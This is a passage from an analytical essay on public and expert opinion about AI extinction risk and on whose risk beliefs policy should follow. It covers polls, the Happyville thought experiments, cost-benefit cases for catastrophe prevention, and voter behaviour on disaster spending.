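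However, the two groups ranked the harms similarly. Both thought an existential catastrophe was much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but would be much worse if it happened. The groups differed most on deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, which voters rated as especially damaging.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences and offered each a $50 gift card. Only 120 agreed to take part, so experts with strong views on AI risk may be over-represented. The researchers do not claim to know whether voters or experts are closer to the truth. Voters may be too alarmed, or experts may play down risks that their own work creates.

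More than half of voters and more than half of experts wanted international bodies, treaties or non-governmental organisations to manage the risks. Voters were warier of national governments than experts were, but about 26% of voters would give the job to technology companies, compared with 15% of experts.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) found a slightly different pattern in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate developments from a list of 71. The experts thought the developments were more likely than the public did, but less risky and more beneficial. The two studies are compatible because Brauner and colleagues' list included benefits, such as AI creating many jobs, as well as threats. Experts seem to expect more from AI in general than the public does, but less harm from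 it.

Estimates of the chance of extinction show a similar gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave far higher figures. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) mentions an earlier survey in which Americans gave a median of 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

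That 15% is three times the median estimate Americans gave in other surveys for extinction from *all* causes, even though one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. The surveys used different samples, but the estimates probably differ partly because a named cause is easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people tend to judge a possibility more likely when it is described in more detail. A poll that asks only about AI may therefore make the public look more pessimistic than a poll about the future in general.

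### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Three national polls asked Americans about AI and human survival between May and September 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports results from Public First's survey of 2,064 adults for Politico. The third poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

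| Reported by | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% said this was likely |
| The Express Tribune | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% said "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned |

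Polls give some basis for saying that 17%, 27%, 63% or 73% of Americans fear extinction from AI. The 73% figure counts everyone who is at least somewhat concerned, which could include a person who puts the chance at 1%. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning either. The later polls followed new warnings about rogue AI agents, so opinion may have shifted after June, but the change in wording makes it impossible to say by how much.

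In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

Americans have become more politically divided in their concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. Since then, concern has risen to 61% among liberals, while it is 44% among conservatives. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, which may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried. Still, 60% of Trump voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk, not far below the 70% of Kamala Harris voters who did.

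In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many also distrust politicians on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. In it, 23% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 21% said the Republicans would, but 39% said they could trust neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

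Most people want the government to do more. In February and March, 65% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

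This does not look like the passivity that Jeleva and Rossignol's model predicts for distrustful citizens. But distrust of the companies may counteract distrust of politicians, since someone who trusts neither may still want politicians to restrain executives if the alternative is that nobody does. Many people also seem to want somebody other than politicians to set the standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

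Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would evidently prefer a slowdown.

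The highest support for a pause comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. It is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch if nobody mentions what it would cost. The advocates' results agree in direction with those of independent pollsters, but their exact percentages deserve less weight.

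### When nobody mentions AI first

People can express strong views about a danger they would not have thought of on their own. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without prompting, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which British people chose up to three causes from a list.

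| Cause | Chosen from a list, 2023 | Written without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

Nearly everyone in the later survey gave three answers, while people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two on average, so most of the shares should have gone up. The share naming AI instead fell by almost half. The share naming nuclear weapons also fell, but many people simply wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. Three-quarters mentioned either war or weapons of mass destruction.

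Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations for the low figure for AI. Some people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Others may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, unless they see it listed as an acceptable answer. The first explanation seems more likely, because people have little reason to feel embarrassed when filling in an anonymous online form. The survey took place two years before the warnings of September 2026, so the share might well be higher now.

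When the Existential Risk Observatory asked a similar open question earlier, about 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

Even people who think AI will probably cause extinction rarely treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought this likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected it. Extinction similarly ranked sixth out of eight in Coleman and colleagues' survey, but the poll result is more surprising because these voters had just said that the catastrophe was likely.

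Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger remains theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but support one in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have already felt the effects of AI. People who call the danger "likely" may also mean only that they can imagine it. Someone who really expected AI to kill her family would surely care more about that than about petrol prices, unless she thought politicians could not prevent it.

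### Why a company might warn about its own product

AI executives' warnings about AI look like statements against their own interest, because they invite regulation and lawsuits and may frighten customers away. Judges usually exclude second-hand statements, but they may admit one that was against the speaker's interest, on the theory that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Companies with dangerous products have more often denied the danger. Cigarette makers, for example, denied for decades that smoking caused cancer.

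Some of the warnings also came before there was a product to sell. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he co-founded OpenAI, which he now runs. People with less to gain have said similar things. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest prize for their work on AI, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to Landymore, the researcher also said the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

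Sceptics reply that the warnings do the companies very little harm. The warnings mostly concern future systems, so customers have no reason to stop using today's products, and the companies carry on building. Sceptics also argue that the warnings appeal to investors, because a technology that could end the world must be extremely powerful.

The warnings could also lead to rules that benefit the companies issuing them. A large company can afford a licence and a team of safety testers more easily than a start-up can. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect them from competition with each other, and in most industries regulators would suspect a cartel. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI systems. A month later, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI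 law. A sceptic would say that OpenAI supported the idea of regulation but resisted specific rules.

Both accounts may be right. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws shut down their competitors. The fact that bootleggers profited did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Similarly, an executive can sincerely fear AI and also notice that a particular rule would hurt her rivals.

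A company's interests can also lead it to play down the danger, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest for AI experts. How much to discount a company's warning depends on how likely the company would be to give the same warning if there were no danger, which outsiders can only guess. They can more easily judge the rules a company proposes, because they can work out who would gain from them. Suspicion of a company's motives therefore seems a better reason to examine its proposed rules closely than to dismiss the risk, especially when people with no commercial interest also think the risk is real.

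Some critics of the warnings say that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

About half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In another poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. If both polls describe the same public, at least 24% of Americans think the leaders are sincere about the danger and still don't trust them. These views are compatible, because someone who believes that an executive fears his product but keeps building it has good reason to distrust his judgement.

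Pollsters can measure what people think of AI company leaders' motives, but not how much those opinions affect belief in the danger. To measure that, researchers would need to give randomly chosen groups the same warning from different sources, such as a chief executive, a former employee with no shares and a university scientist. The chief executive should be the least persuasive source if people suspect marketing, but the most persuasive if they treat the warning as a confession.

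### An audience at Harvard

Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares studied how people's views changed after they heard in person the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI. On 11 March 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that AI models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions at the end.

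About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it largely without outside interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Of the rest, 29 chose a higher range the second time and six chose a lower one.

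People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert result amounts to two people, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject well is more convincing, and the groups had given similar estimates before the event. It is also what one would expect if people respond to new information, since those who already knew the arguments had less to learn. But newcomers would also change their estimates the most if the talk were persuasive and wrong, because they would know fewer of the objections. Kestin and Soares suggest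 that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments.

The audience was far from typical. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The assumption that companies would face little interference probably also raised their answers. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

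The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have given higher answers because they felt the occasion called for them. The researchers also did not ask again later, and in Guiso and Jappelli's experiment the effect of reading about a flood had disappeared after three months. Soares had an interest in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, though he and Kestin set out most of these limitations themselves.

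### What support in a poll is worth in money

The polls show that most Americans want someone to reduce the risks of AI, but the questions about standards, speed and pauses do not measure how much anyone would pay for this. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" comes closest, because it at least includes a drawback.

Many respondents, though, do not see slower development as a drawback. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes thought AI was developing too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A driver like him who expected AI to cost him $2,000 in wages next year, and thought a pause would prevent this, would support the pause even if he saw no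 risk of extinction. A software seller who expected to earn $2,000 from AI next year might also support it, because she thought the lower risk was worth giving up the money. A pollster would count both as supporters, although only the seller's support shows a willingness to pay for safety.

Politicians can still learn from polls whether a proposal would be popular and whether support crosses party lines, but not whether people would keep supporting it if it raised their taxes, or whether they would pay more for a large reduction in risk than for a small one. To find out, researchers could describe a programme that would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from, say, 5% to 4%, and randomly vary its cost to the respondent's household. They would also need to ask whether the respondent expected to gain or lose from slower AI development, to separate how much people value safety from how much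 they value keeping their jobs.

Economists can estimate what people should be willing to pay to reduce the risk from AI if they treat it like other dangers. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the roughly $10 million at which the US government values a statistical life. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. The calculation applies a value based on very small risks to a much larger one, and few households could pay that much. It also assumes that people believe the risk is 1%. A voter who thinks the warnings are marketing would put the benefit far lower, however much she values her life.

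A pause may appeal to distrustful voters for the same reason as the ban in Jeleva and Rossignol's model, but that ban is worth paying for only because people expect it to work. Voters can't see what companies do inside their data centres, and Trump argues that China would gain an advantage if American companies slowed down. Someone who doubts for these reasons that a pause would work could tell a pollster that she favours one and still refuse to pay for it.

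## Whose beliefs should risk policy follow

When citizens reject an expert estimate, officials must decide whether to act on the estimate or on the citizens' beliefs. Portney (1992) illustrated this problem in *Trouble in Happyville* with an imaginary town of 1,000 adults. All of them believe that a natural substance in the drinking water may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate, and each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's Director of Environmental Protection has consulted the ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. All ten find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses, and would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The Director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened.

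Portney asked readers to estimate the yearly benefits of removing the substance. Economists generally measure benefits by willingness to pay, which gives $1 million. But the treatment would prevent no cancers, which suggests the benefits are zero.

In a second version of the story, a company polluted the water and faces a lawsuit. Portney asked whether a reader who had answered $1 million would also make the company pay damages of $1 million a year for a harm that the best assessors cannot find. Letting frightened people spend their own money is easier to justify than making others pay. National programmes against catastrophe raise the same difficulty, because taxpayers who do not share the fear must also pay.

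### The populist and the paternalist

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two well-meaning Directors of a town whose residents think their water is dangerous. The *populist* maximises the residents' welfare according to their beliefs, and the *paternalist* maximises it according to the Director's own. The populist invests in cleaning the water. The paternalist may do so too, even without sharing that belief, because it leads residents to change their behaviour in ways that reduce their welfare.

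Suppose the residents think that drinking the water gives each of them a 9 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer every year, and that cooking and washing with it adds another 6 in 100,000. If they value a statistical life at $10 million, each resident would pay up to $900 a year to avoid the first risk and $600 to avoid the second. Bottled water costs $400 a year and removes the first risk, so they buy it and put up with the second. A treatment plant they trusted would save each resident the $400 and remove the risk they would pay $600 to avoid, for a total of Portney's $1,000.

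The populist counts the full $1,000. The paternalist knows that the danger does not exist and leaves out the $600, but counts the $400 that each resident actually spends on bottled water. Both Directors build the plant if it costs $300 per resident each year, but only the populist builds it at $700. Some residents might also switch to sugary drinks or an untested well, and the paternalist would count the damage to their health.

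This argument works only if the residents believe the plant works. People who distrust every official might keep buying bottled water. If only half the residents went back to tap water, the average saving would be $200, and the $300 plant would not be worth building.

The paternalist's arithmetic would also favor a sham plant that cost $50 and fooled everyone, since it would bring the same $400 saving as a real one at a sixth of the price. But the residents would be paying for a lie, and if they found out, they would have good reason to ignore the Director's next warning, which might be true.

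### When the danger is real

Now suppose the water does carry these risks and the residents refuse to believe it. The table shows how much each of the two Directors values the treatment per resident per year.

| Is the water dangerous? | Do residents think so? | Value to the populist | Value to the paternalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $0 | $0 |
| No | Yes | $1,000 | $400 |
| Yes | Yes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
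| Yes | No | $0 | $1,500 |

The populist would not treat the dangerous water in the disbelieving town. The paternalist has more reason to treat it there than in a town that accepts the danger, because people who see no danger don't protect themselves. They don't buy bottled water, so they bear the full $900 risk from drinking as well as the $600 risk from cooking and washing. If the plant cost $1,200 per resident, the paternalist would build it only in the disbelieving town. Similarly, a government might store more masks for a population that does not expect a pandemic, because few households will have bought their own.

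In this example, treatment is worth more to the paternalist when residents misjudge the danger, whether they overestimate or underestimate it. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds something similar in a more general model. In many situations, the change in policy depends on how far citizens' beliefs are from the regulator's, not on the direction of their error.

People may also respond to protection by taking more risks. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, point out that Salanié and Treich's model leaves this out. They cite research in which drivers with antilock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, and had no fewer accidents per hour on the road. In their own model, people who underestimate a risk are sometimes better off in less safe surroundings, because they then take more care. Such behavior matters less for tap water than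 for a flood wall, which may encourage people to build houses behind it. A paternalist who counted only the homes already there would overestimate the wall's value.

### Fear, and paying for information

Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, makes welfare depend on both objective and perceived risk, because fear makes people suffer even when nothing is going to happen to them. An earlier paper, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, takes the partly paternalist position that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences. But expected welfare includes the mental suffering that comes with perceived risk, so even on this view policy cannot ignore a fear just because it is mistaken.

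The Happyville example has so far left out this suffering. If worry lowers each resident's well-being as much as losing $250 a year would, and the plant would end that worry, treatment is worth $650 to the paternalist and $1,250 to the populist. The paternalist would now build a plant that cost $500.

In practice, officials would struggle to measure the $250, because what people say they would pay combines relief from worry with the value of the cancers they expect to avoid, and only the relief is real. Counting relief from fear as a benefit also gives some people a reason to spread fear. For example, a firm that sold treatment plants could raise the official estimate of its product's benefits by frightening the town.

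Johansson-Stenman also considers how much a government should spend on information that corrects people's beliefs. Information that convinced the residents their water was safe would be worth the same $650 as the plant, because they would stop worrying and stop buying bottled water. An information campaign that cost $50 per resident would be worth trying if it had more than a 1 in 13 chance of success. The Director seems to have no chance of convincing the residents, but they might listen to the campaign group's assessors if the assessors spoke to them directly.

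Warnings about real dangers can also fail because people think regulators are too cautious. The blog post *Robin, Radon, and Regulation* discusses an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who observes that safety regulators usually care more about safety than the public does. If a regulator advises against a product but leaves people free to buy it, they may reasonably discount the advice. Hanson thinks this helps explain why regulators ban products instead of labelling them. In Jeleva and Rossignol's model, by contrast, distrustful voters may want the ban themselves.

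### Sunstein's case for following the evidence

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's view of environmental dangers with that of its own experts. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reports that the public's main health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites. The experts rated none of these as a high concern. They gave high ratings to indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, but the public ranked these two last. The agency noticed that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's list. If its experts were right, it could have saved more lives with the same money.

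Sunstein, a legal scholar, concludes that policy should generally follow the science, because ordinary people make predictable mistakes of fact. They judge how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. Officials have the same habit, and elected ones also respond to the public's alarm, so a few vivid events can draw money away from less memorable dangers that kill more people.

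A defender of this view can add that it respects citizens more than it seems to, because if people have simply made a mistake, a policy based on the evidence follows the belief they would hold after thinking it through.

### Slovic's reply

Sunstein was reviewing a collection of papers by Paul Slovic, the psychologist who studied dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic drew a different lesson from much the same evidence. In his view, laypeople have a "rival rationality" that deserves respect. Their dread of nuclear power, for example, reflects concerns that a death toll omits. Experts can estimate deaths, but they have no special authority on how much these other concerns should matter.

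Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar point at a hearing in 1994. He said Americans know that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do, but fear the reactors more anyway. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

One way to separate values from mistakes is to ask whether people would still object if they accepted the experts' facts. The residents of Happyville would stop paying for treatment once they believed the water was harmless, so Sunstein has the better argument in that case. Slovic's argument is stronger for the laypeople in his research, who feared nuclear power even though they estimated its death toll in a typical year roughly correctly.

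Many political disputes about risk fit neither description well. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) describes research on *cultural cognition*, the tendency to judge evidence about a danger by whether it suits one's view of society. In a 2016 survey, 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans said that human activity was warming the planet. Careless thinking alone is unlikely to explain conservatives' disagreement with scientists, because they tend to agree with scientists about the safety of nuclear power. More careful thought may not resolve the disagreement, since people can use it to defend what they already believe. This weakens the claim that a policy based on the evidence follows what citizens would believe on reflection.

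Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan concluded that governments should treat such beliefs much as they treat values. Christiansen and Hallsson largely reject this, and they seem right, because whether the planet is warming does not depend on anyone's politics, and a flood will damage the houses of people who thought it impossible. Christiansen and Hallsson also find problems with Sunstein's alternative of leaving the decision to experts who weigh costs and benefits.

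### A risk on which experts disagree

Happyville's Director has ten assessors who agree, but the estimates of nuclear war risk that Shulman and Thornley cite differ enormously. Martin Hellman, an engineer, put the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis leads to nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.02% and 0.5%. At a constant yearly risk, the chance over a century would be between 2% and 39%. Several expert and superforecaster estimates average 0.38% a year for any nuclear war between the two countries, or about 32% over a century. Ord's figure for a full-scale war is 5%, and Shulman and Thornley's own is about 3%. These estimates cover somewhat different events, but Hellman's range alone is wide enough to change a decision. A treaty that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the chance of war over a century by 0.2 percentage points at the bottom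 of his range and by 3.9 at the top.

A government that follows the evidence still has to choose which of these figures to use. Sunstein accepts that science often leaves such gaps. Using the highest estimate is cautious, while using the lowest risks doing too little. The choice between them is not purely scientific, so Slovic has a stronger case here than in Happyville. Citizens are entitled to a say in whether an unnecessary treaty would be worse than a war that a treaty might have prevented.

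But people's values can't tell a government how likely a catastrophe is, and their fear may hardly depend on its probability. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* discusses an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee on what people would pay to avoid something unpleasant. They would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a $20 penalty as to avoid a 1% chance of it. For an electric shock, the amount rose only from $7 to $10. If people feel about nuclear war as they do about the shock, a populist government would spend nearly the same on the treaty whether the risk was 2% or 39%, although the treaty would do about twenty times as much good at 39%.

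It therefore seems best for experts to publish the full range of their estimates and explain why they disagree, and for elected representatives to decide how cautious to be within that range. Citizens would still have to believe that the true figure probably lies within it.

### Catastrophe prevention as ordinary public spending

Shulman and Thornley want governments to judge catastrophe prevention by the same cost-benefit analysis that they already apply to road safety and pollution. Their example is a set of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control and research on AI safety. The calculation has five steps:

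1. The measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. They would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
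5. The benefits might come only at the end of the decade, and the government counts later benefits for less. At 7% a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the cost by almost $250 billion. About 80% of the benefits, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the case does not depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious and think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic.

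This method uses citizens' values but experts' probabilities, which makes Shulman and Thornley paternalists about the facts, in Salanié and Treich's terms. The $7 million reflects the choices people make about small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. The 0.1-point reduction is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

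Fairly modest distrust can reverse the result. The measures break even when they lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. A citizen who gives the 0.1-point figure half weight, and otherwise expects no benefit, would value the measures at $323 billion and oppose them. If the figure were 0.5 points, she would support them unless she gave it less than about an eighth of full weight. If she thought the chance of a global catastrophe this decade was below 0.06%, she would oppose the measures even if they eliminated the risk.

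Shulman and Thornley argue that their policy would be democratically acceptable because it would not ask people to pay much more than is in their own interest. That is true for citizens who accept the probabilities of catastrophe used in the argument, but the rest would think the policy charges about $1,200 per American for very little benefit.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, a risk of roughly 1% a year, and one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The proposed pandemic measures would cost slightly less, about $30 billion.

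This should persuade more people, because anyone can look up past pandemics and remember the last one. But a citizen still has to believe the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics. If she thinks they would prevent only a tenth, she would value them at $16 billion a year and would support them only if she also expected some protection from even worse pandemics.

### Who should set the estimates

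In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to leaving the study of existential risk to a small group whose values few people share. They argue that many of the field's best-known writers believe that a good future would contain as many happy lives as possible, that people should change human nature through technology, and that the far future matters more than the present. They call the field elitist, meaning that it influences decisions and that a random sample of the population would be unlikely to resemble it. A few very rich donors have provided much of its funding, and its ideas appear in a report by the UN Secretary-General.

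Values can enter an estimate through the definition of the event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers any permanent failure to reach a very advanced level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would include a future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress. A citizen who hears a figure for "existential catastrophe" may assume it refers only to disasters. Cremer and Kemp want a more varied group of researchers, a clearer separation between studying extinction and deciding what future would be good, and public deliberation about the policies the field recommends.

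They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. A probability estimate is not more accurate just because a representative group of people chose it. The public's estimates of extinction risk also vary enormously depending on how the question is asked, so a government could not just use them instead.

Shulman and Thornley's method answers part of the objection, because it uses the public's values instead of the field's. They say that people who care most about the far future should try to persuade their fellow citizens rather than press governments to spend more than the public is willing to pay. For example, if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that could help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government should spend up to $1.65 billion a year on them. But the probabilities still come from the kind of experts Cremer and Kemp criticise.

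Citizens could have more influence over those probabilities without having to estimate them. A jury that cannot repeat a laboratory test can still hear from experts on both sides and ask who paid them. In Happyville, the Director chose all ten assessors, and the residents might have believed the same answer if they had chosen the assessors themselves.

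## How public attitudes reach disaster and catastrophe policy

Elected politicians can't simply choose between the evidence and the public's beliefs, because voters can remove them. Many political scientists have blamed voters for low spending on mitigation, which political scientists usually call prevention or preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. Voters might be too short-sighted to want more preparation, or too distrustful to pay for it.

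### Votes for relief but not for prevention

The best-known evidence that voters are short-sighted about disaster policy comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in almost all of the 3,141 US counties. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more money in the three years before the election, controlling for the county's usual vote and national swings.

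Disaster relief spending seemed to win votes for the president's party. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Disaster preparedness was probably very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on it, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage by the next election, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Including later years raises the estimate to about $15 per dollar, with a wide margin of error, from roughly $3 to $27. Additional projects might save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones.

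Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their results do not suggest simple impatience. Voters responded about equally to relief in the last year before an election and relief over the last three years. They did not reward preparedness projects even when the projects began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about who deserved the credit is unlikely to be the main explanation.

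Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward help of that kind, such as a grant to strengthen their own roofs. The results may therefore reflect gratitude for direct payments more than indifference to prevention.

Malhotra later used the same findings on the politics site Good Authority to explain why the United States was poorly equipped for a pandemic. But election results cannot show why voters fail to reward prevention. Voters may not want a levee, may want one but never hear that the government built it, or may suspect that somebody made money from it.

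### When voters suspect the spender

Even fully rational voters might punish a politician for spending money on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model how voters' uncertainty about politicians' motives can discourage prevention.

Suppose that 20 of 100 mayors are corrupt and like levee contracts because they can take a share of the money. Corrupt mayors propose a levee 90% of the time, whether or not the town needs one. Honest mayors propose one only when the town needs it, which is 30% of the time. So 18 corrupt mayors and 24 honest ones propose a levee. If a voter's mayor proposes one, the chance that he is corrupt is 18 in 42, or 43%. An unknown challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so she votes for the challenger. If her mayor proposes nothing, the chance that he is corrupt is about 3%, and she re-elects him.

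Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs will therefore stop proposing levees, even where towns need them. Once honest mayors stop, a proposal becomes even stronger evidence of corruption. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention but still re-elect them very often.

These voters would need assurance about the spending, such as an independent audit, rather than better evidence about the danger, to change their votes. In the laboratory experiment in *Who Do You Trust?*, players similarly contributed less when their leader could profit from exaggerating the cost of prevention.

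Voters have some reason to suspect corruption in disaster spending. *Don't Blame the Weather* reports that American states that received more federal disaster aid had more corruption convictions in the next few years. But that aid went to places that disasters had already struck, and voters reward relief. Unless voters think relief is easier to check than prevention, fear of corruption can't explain why they reward only relief.

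Strange voting patterns are also weak evidence that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* shows that a disaster no politician could have prevented can still change how rational people vote, because it gives them new information about the incumbent.

### What Americans say they want

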